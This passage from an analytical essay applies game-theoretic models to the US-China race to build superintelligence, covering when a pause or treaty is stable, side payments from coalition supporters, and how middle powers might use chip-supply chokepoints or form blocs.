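Compensating the laggard is hard to arrange. A leader could promise it a fifth of the prize, but nobody could enforce the promise once the leader had superintelligence. If the leader handed over chips or research in advance, it would shrink its own lead and make the laggard more willing to race. If the gap fell to 0.08, the leader's chance of winning would be about 69 per cent, inside the range that works at $C=1$, but the laggard would then keep pausing only if $C$ were at least 2.57. Concessions on trade or territory made at the start avoid both problems, because the laggard doesn't have to rely on a promise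 and the leader keeps its lead.

The terms of a treaty determine what happens to the lead, even if they never mention it. A freeze on all frontier training keeps the two states roughly where they are. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the laggard reach the same level. Lifting American export controls as part of the deal would help the laggard catch up faster. A Chinese government with little concern about losing control of AI would reject the freeze, and an American government with little concern about it would reject the ceiling.

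### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries in their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most tasks, gets a payoff of $A$, and the other gets $B$. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by $c$. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability $x < 1/2$.

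Say that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and $x$ is a quarter. Each country expects 6 if both keep to the baseline. Accelerating alone gives it $8-c$, so it is tempted whenever $c$ is below 2. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

If $c$ is larger than that, the countries face a coordination problem, in which both keep to the baseline if each expects the other to. But if one accelerates, the other's best reply is always to do the same, because a second fast programme adds no further danger. In Roussel and colleagues' game, only the winner's choice creates danger, so a leader can reduce the risk by pausing alone.

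That assumption also affects how a gap changes the prospects for agreement. In the RAND model, the temptation is the rise in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by the size of the prize. With the chances from Roussel and colleagues' game, the rise is 32 points for either state at parity, 26 for the laggard at a gap of 0.2, and 9 for the leader. The laggard is again the holdout, but restraining it takes a smaller $c$ than at parity. So a gap makes agreement easier if any reckless programme endangers everyone, and harder if only the winner's recklessness matters. The first assumption seems closer to the truth if a developer can lose control of an AI before winning anything.

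In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn returns on ordinary AI work. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If $c$ is 1 in the example above, so that cheating gains 1 once AGI arrives, and there is a 10 per cent chance of arrival in each round, the baseline has to earn only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 per cent chance, it has to earn 1 more. If the countries can also punish a cheat by accelerating for ever, and AGI is distant enough, cooperation only requires that both earn more in the meantime when both keep to the baseline than when both accelerate.

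Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the two assumptions that make racing attractive: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know it. If so, they argue, a state falling behind has reason to attack its rival's programme, and a race also carries a high risk of losing control of the system. Even a successful project would threaten democracy in the winning country, because the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else there.

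Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, which supports their claim that verification need not be perfect. But that threshold depends on the assumption that a joint pause is five times as good as racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

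Those payoffs are also the same for both states, so they don't show why the leader would refuse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, neither state has a reason to break the ban once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. The capability gap does not affect this threshold, because a state that builds alone is certain to win, whether it started ahead or behind.

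The gap does affect whether a state wants the ban at all. According to a footnote to the post, the leader may prefer a race to a ban when the risk is low. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning would prefer the race whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about 7.8 per cent. A ban removes a prize that the leader was more likely to win, so the leader gives up more than the laggard.

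The laggard's threat of attack, by contrast, makes a treaty more attractive to the leader. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China or Russia might use cyber operations or a limited strike against American data centres if they expected to lose their nuclear deterrent. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, such a threat raises the chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If it added just 7 percentage points to the 10 per cent in their example, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would prefer an equal treaty.

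But threats can also make cooperation less likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China in a game where both would grow fastest by cooperating, yet sabotage is each country's best policy whatever the other does. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable, as does repeating it. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

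### Races with many moves

Apart from the repeated games, the models above let each state decide only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rival firms can change speed at any moment. Each firm's profit falls as its rival advances, so capability is partly a prize. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leader's capability is ahead of safety.

Restraint in this game means that the leader slows or stops while the laggard races to catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. The laggard's progress adds no danger while it stays behind, but it cuts into the leader's profit. The leader accepts that loss only when it values the lower risk of disaster more. If safety research is too far behind, waiting for it would take too long, so the leader races forever.

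The leader's best strategy depends on what the laggard will do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts level with safety research and slightly ahead of the laggard. If the laggard will slow down after drawing level, the leader does best to let it catch up. If the laggard will keep racing, the leader does better to race too, since racing at once gets it 0.3448 and slowing temporarily gets it 0.3396.

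Which of these patterns can last depends on how dangerous the race is. When the danger is low, sides that start level cannot sustain restraint. When it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed, both are stable when the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

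Fiercer rivalry widens this middle range. With a constant disaster rate, raising the harm of a rival's progress from 1 to 1.5 lowers the bottom of the range from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the top unchanged. Rivals that race side by side then cancel out more of each other's gains, so racing is worth less to both. Faster safety research also helps, because it lowers both limits.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. When firms hide their most advanced systems until deployment, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if this delay in responding is short enough. *Racing to Ruin (2026)* describes a similar problem when disaster risk is high. Each firm would stop if the other did, but with imperfect monitoring the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first.

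But less information can help in other ways. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be easier to sustain when states are unsure how large the gap between them is, in line with an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how states invest in safety when they don't know each other's capability, and Abraham and colleagues cite that study as evidence that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

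The two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. A state has less reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is behind, but it also has less reason to comply if it can't see whether its rival is cheating. Inspectors would therefore help most if they checked compliance without revealing how capable each side's systems are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry that a lagging state will gamble.

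### More players and different beliefs

A two-player model is a reasonable simplification while two countries hold most of the compute, but adding players would probably make a pause harder. Roussel and colleagues expect this because of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's results. If a third state can race while the first two pause, each of the two gains less safety from pausing and is more likely to lose the prize.

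Another simplification is that the race ends when one state wins. The losing state might still build its own superintelligence, and could lose control of it. Roussel and colleagues leave this to future work. In a reply to a comment, the LessWrong poster argues that this possibility would strengthen the case for restraint, because if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, a high enough risk makes pausing the best choice whatever the other side does. Abraham and colleagues note that a latecomer might also benefit from the leader's work. That would shrink the prize for winning and weaken the temptation to accelerate.

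Treating each country as a single player also leaves out domestic political pressures. Roussel and colleagues give the example of American presidents, who face an election every four years. A party that expects to lose office may care more about the next vote than about a race that ends after it.

The assumption that both states agree about the danger matters more. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a government's concern combines its beliefs about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe (risk) and how bad that would be ($C$). The thresholds depend on risk × $(1+C)$. The table shows the results of the game's formulas for a gap of 0.2 when each state holds its own beliefs, with the speed gained from racing kept at 0.15.

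| What the pause does to the lead | Concern the leader needs | Concern the laggard needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves it | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Levels it | 0.48 | 0 |

With a $C$ of 3, a leader that keeps its lead would pause if it put the risk at about 2.3 per cent or more, while the laggard would pause only at 17 per cent or more. If the pause erased the lead, the leader's threshold would be 12 per cent.

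Each agreement therefore depends on a different government's concern about AI risk. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe, and in November Xi called for keeping AI under human control. If those statements reflect what the two governments believe, an agreement that preserved the American lead would be more likely to succeed, because it requires little concern from Washington and a great deal from Beijing. It would still need some concern from Washington, since a leading state that puts the risk at zero will race under either agreement.

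## What states without frontier capability can change

Most governments have no frontier AI programme to hold back and no say in how seriously Washington and Beijing take the danger. In the twelve-state example, each of the ten small states has 1 per cent of the world's capacity, so its restraint adds little, however much it cares about the danger. To reduce the danger, it has to change what the two leaders do. It could pay them, bargain as part of a larger group, or withhold something they need.

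### Paying from outside the agreement

Li and colleagues took the idea of supporters, states that pay for an agreement without joining it, from Ansink, Weikard and Withagen's *International environmental agreements with support* (2019). Peacekeeping missions often work this way, with a few countries sending troops and others sending money.

Ansink and Withagen's working paper *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (2016) gives an example with 50 equal states, of which three join without help. In a coalition of four, each member gets 54 but could get 55.5 by leaving, so the four are 6 short in total. Payments among the four can't close this gap, but a payment from an outsider can. An outsider's payoff rises from 55.5 to 61.5 when the coalition grows from three to four, so it can pay the missing 6 and be no worse off.

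But the supporter then ends up with 55.5, the same as before, while the other 45 outsiders get 61.5 and pay nothing, so every outsider would rather someone else paid. Paying makes sense for a supporter only if the coalition would shrink without its money. If it expected the other supporters to cover its share, it would pay nothing, and they would reason the same way. Ansink and Withagen therefore assume that each supporter expects at least one state to leave the coalition if it stops paying.

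Under that assumption, the number of supporters needed rises quickly as the coalition grows. Adding one member takes one supporter, adding two takes three, and adding ten takes 33. With 33 supporters and 13 members, the world's payoff is 9,183, compared with 2,763 when three states cooperate without support. Full cooperation would give 62,500, so support closes about 11 per cent of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation.

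An all-or-nothing scheme would do much better. In a 1993 version by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, the supporters bring in every other state. Under the formulas in the 50-state example, 16 supporters could pay for a coalition of the other 34, which would close 61 per cent of the gap. Each supporter would pay about 1,087 and be left with 85, which is more than the 55.5 it would get without the scheme but less than the 1,105 each member would get.

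Such a scheme needs all 16 supporters, because 15 could not afford to bring in everyone else. The threat to abandon it if one dropped out is hard to believe, because the remaining 15 would do better to pay for a coalition of 32 and keep about 83 each. The state that dropped out would get 1,041 instead of 85.

Li and colleagues estimate that the number of supporters such a scheme needs is roughly a third of the world's total stakes, counted in units of one high-stakes state. With 15 high-stakes states and 20 others that care a tenth as much, about six supporters are enough. If all 35 cared equally, it would take about 12. In their simulations, the supporters always gained the least from the agreement in percentage terms. They also cite an earlier comparison of strongly unequal developed and developing countries, in which payments from outside the coalition worked better than payments among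 members. Outside payments come from states that would otherwise benefit for free.

A pact between the United States and China would be cheaper to support than a large coalition, because a pair always has a positive surplus. In the earlier example with equal stakes and capacities of 5 and 1, the pact left the United States 1.5 worse off and China 4.5 better off. If China refused to compensate its rival, outsiders could do so. The pact adds 6 units of restraint, so outsiders whose combined stakes were a quarter of one leader's would gain 1.5, enough to cover the American loss.

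Suppose ten such outsiders each have a thirtieth of a leader's stakes and gain 0.2 from the pact. Covering the payment takes at least eight of them. Those eight would pay 0.19 each and keep almost nothing, while the other two would keep the full 0.2. China would have the most to gain by waiting for the small states to pay, since it would keep all 4.5.

Ansink and Withagen suggest a third-party fund that pays out only when the receivers meet their targets, to stop a leader from taking the money and carrying on as before. For AI, this would require inspectors who could verify the restraint.

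### Bargaining as one bloc

Small states would avoid some of these problems if they acted as a single state. The surplus formula shows why. When a coalition has three members, the bracket for each one depends on the stakes of the other two, $j$ and $k$, and simplifies to

$$2(\alpha_j^2+\alpha_k^2)-(\alpha_j+\alpha_k)^2=(\alpha_j-\alpha_k)^2.$$

Payments can hold any three members together, because a square can't be negative. If the ten small states merged, the twelve-state coalition would have three members, so payments could hold it together.

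In the harder case, each small state has stakes of 0.3 and each leader has stakes of 3. If the ten small states merge, they have stakes of 3 and a capacity of 10. The table shows what each party would gain by staying in the full coalition, before payments, in units of $b^2/2c$.

| Party | Ten separate small states | One bloc |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −2,250 | −2,250 |
| China | +990 | +990 |
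| The ten small states together | −579 | +1,260 |
| Coalition surplus | −1,839 | 0 |

If the bloc left, it would lose ten times as much from the leaders' cutbacks as each of the ten states would separately, because the bloc has as much at stake as China. So it gains by staying and can help China pay the United States.

With a surplus of zero, the coalition would fail if the bloc or China counted a dollar paid to the United States as a loss of even slightly more than a dollar. The surplus is larger when the three parties' stakes differ. If each small state has stakes of 0.1, the bloc has stakes of 1, and merging raises the surplus from 84 to 360.

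The world gains from the merger, but the small states may not. The next table compares the small states' payoffs in the harder case, in units of $b^2/c$, assuming bloc members share equally.

| What the ten small states do | Total contributions | Payoff of each small state |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside a pact of the two leaders | 543 | 163 |
| Four join with payments and six stay outside | 679 | at least 193 inside, 204 outside |
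| Merge and join as a bloc | 900 | 167 |

For states without frontier capability, merging into a bloc is slightly better than staying outside a two-member pact. It is worse than a coalition that some of them join while others free-ride, because a bloc can free-ride only on the leaders and must help pay them. A small state that expected four others to join the leaders would have no reason to give up its independence first.

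The calculation also assumes that a bloc decides as one. The European Union comes closest, and has bargained successfully as one, as when it settled the terms of Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization in the year Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol. It decides most trade policy by majority vote, but it has been slower on AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and the EU signed only in late June 2026, after Japan and South Korea. EU governments still compete over where data centres will go and whose companies will lead.

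The EU finds it even harder to agree on money, because its long-term budget needs the agreement of every member and new sources of revenue also need national ratification. A single government could therefore veto a side payment like the bloc's in the example. In 2025 the EU said it hoped to raise 20 billion euros for very large AI data centres. When it invited bids in July 2026, it offered up to 10 billion in public funds, about half of it from the EU itself. On spending, the EU is more like 27 states deciding whether to contribute than one state with large stakes.

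### Chokepoints in the chip supply

A state with little compute may still control something that everyone with a lot of compute has to buy. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, and a larger share of the revenue from the most advanced ones. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, sold about four fifths of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and the American firm Micron sold most of the rest.

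These positions give different amounts of power. Making chips requires every step in the supply chain, so the only supplier of one step can stop production. The Netherlands is such a supplier, which makes it pivotal in the strict sense. South Korea is not pivotal, because Micron would still sell memory during a Korean embargo, though at a much higher price. Power also depends on how quickly a cutoff takes effect. ASML's installed machines would keep printing chips for years after it stopped selling new ones, while a halt in deliveries of finished chips would be felt within months.

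In the contribution game, a state that controls a chokepoint has a capacity to contribute that its own AI programme does not give it. It can hold back other countries' AI development by refusing to sell, but its own exporters bear the cost while every state shares the benefit.

The best-documented use of a chokepoint is the Dutch control of ASML's exports. In 2019, under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, and ASML has never delivered one to China. Since September 2023 the government has also required licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Chinese chipmakers lack the best tools, which helps explain why China's AI chips are weaker than American ones.

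But the Netherlands was helping one leader against the other, and using the same power against the United States would be much harder. Brookings notes that American export rules reach some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. It also expects Washington to resist even a cautious effort by middle powers (wealthy or influential states below the rank of the two leaders) to build their own capacity. Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings advises these states not to use their place in the supply chain as leverage, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

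Even an embargo on both leaders would roughly preserve the American lead, because it would stop them from adding chips but leave them the ones they have. In the race game of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard resists this kind of pause. China couldn't vote against an embargo, but it could put more money into its own lithography.

For states that control chokepoints, using them to gain entry to an agreement is more promising than using them as a substitute for one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with a two-member Executive Council, but they expect it may later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea promised to sell only to buyers who accept inspection, cheating would be harder for every party, including the two Council members.

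### What the leaders can offer in return

The states that hold chokepoints also want something, mainly access to the best AI models. The leaders can easily offer access as a side payment, but they can also easily take it away. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. According to Brookings, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily suspended the models for everybody. Washington later lifted the order.

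A deal for access to frontier AI works well even if the provider can stop access at any time, provided the receiving country can stop something too. A country that supplies memory chips month by month can respond to a cut-off by halting shipments, but one that has already built the data centre or signed away its mineral rights has no such leverage. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) recommends chokepoints for this reason. This leverage is useful in almost every future the paper considers, and most useful where progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the strongest motive to restrict access.

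Leaders may also attach conditions to access. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a strategy in which great powers shut out their rival by offering middle powers exclusive deals in exchange for resources or manufacturing capacity. There are already signs of this. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It's unclear whether the letter was sent. China had launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan had signed up to both that and Pax Silica. Competition for members could let small states ask for more in return for joining, but both groups are organised around access and supply, and joining either one doesn't restrain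 anyone.

The largest inducement would be a share of what advanced AI eventually produces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a deal in which the United States and China each promise, before either has won the race, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both could want this because most governments would value a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources more than a one-in-five chance of all of it. If value rose with the square root of the share, for instance, and the whole were worth 1, the guaranteed fifth would be worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Like a leader's promise to compensate a laggard, the deal is weak because the winner would no longer have a reason to keep it.

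A state with no frontier programme is in a weaker position to make this deal. It has no chance of winning that it could agree to give up, so it has to offer something else, such as chips, minerals or participation in inspections, in exchange for a share of the benefits. It then has to trust the winner to deliver that share after the winner no longer needs what it offered. Benefits that arrive while it still has leverage are therefore worth more to it than a larger share promised for later.

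### Proposals for middle powers

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim at independence from the United States and China and only indirectly at restraint. The most ambitious is a shared frontier project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, calls on "bridge powers" to pool computing power, talent and data. It argues that a state without its own frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese ones or fall behind. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

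The gap in compute is much wider. By their figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. They expect a leading training cluster to cost about 21 billion dollars by 2028, and think better methods could make up for some of the shortfall.

Leicht makes a similar case in *The Moonshot*, despite having been among the critics. The critics thought that cheaper models a few months behind might be good enough, that Washington might prove reliable, or that some new technique might make today's spending irrelevant. Leicht came to think the evidence was running against these doubts. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that the effort would cost a group of allied democracies about 500 billion dollars over four years, or 125 billion a year. By comparison,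 five American companies expected to spend more than 700 billion in 2026.

A shared model avoids part of the free-rider problem because its owners can refuse access to countries that didn't pay. That makes it easier to sustain than an agreement on restraint. The shared model could make restraint either harder or easier. It would add a third racer, which would make a pause between the other two harder to keep. But if one authority ran the project, it would be a single party that payments could keep in a coalition of three. The contribution game is misleading here because the bloc's capacity for restraint would increase in the game simply because it had built a dangerous model.

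Under other proposals, middle powers would stay out of the frontier race. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Brookings suggests that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool compute, data and public purchasing for AI in industry, health care and infrastructure, at an expected cost of several hundred billion dollars over several years. Even Japan's flagship effort, Noetra, is planned to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain subject to American law. Tapscott (2026) describes a more political step in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, a charter that Canadian experts wanted Canada and the EU to outline at their summit in Montreal.

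A paper from the research group Forethought recommends nearly the opposite of independence. Its author thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that because the United States needs the help of liberal democracies to beat China, they should offer that help in return for continued access. In the race game, a larger American lead would make the United States more willing, and China less willing, to join a pause that preserves that lead.

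The only proposal aimed directly at stopping superintelligence relies on middle powers to compel the leading AI states. Its treaty would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. Members would then restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and respond to dangerous research with penalties that could rise to complete economic isolation. The threshold is within reach because countries other than the United States and China have about 58 per cent of output and 79 per cent of population. It also reflects exposure to the danger, most of which falls on these countries, whereas a threshold based on compute would let the leading states decide whether the treaty took effect.

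In the contribution game, a penalty for staying out has the same effect as a payment for joining. In the example with equal stakes, either a penalty or a payment of 1.5 would keep the United States in the pact. But penalties also hurt those who impose them, and the United States could offer each member separate terms for dropping out. The plan's supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that defect, but the countries already under pressure would have to impose them. The coalition would therefore depend on governments that were very worried about AI and expected the others not to give in.

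Gideon Rachman doubts that smaller countries can get that far. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published days after the Shenzhen summit, he argued that they are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Countries that buy everything and supply nothing scarce are the most dependent, which is why Chatham House lists specialising in one segment of the supply chain as one realistic option.

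Some useful work requires neither wealth nor leverage. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, includes research on middle powers as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that verify agreements. Neither leading state would trust the other's staff with such inspections, so even a country with no chips could do this work, but only once the leading states have an agreement to verify. In December 2026, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and acknowledged that Britain would need the United States and China on board.
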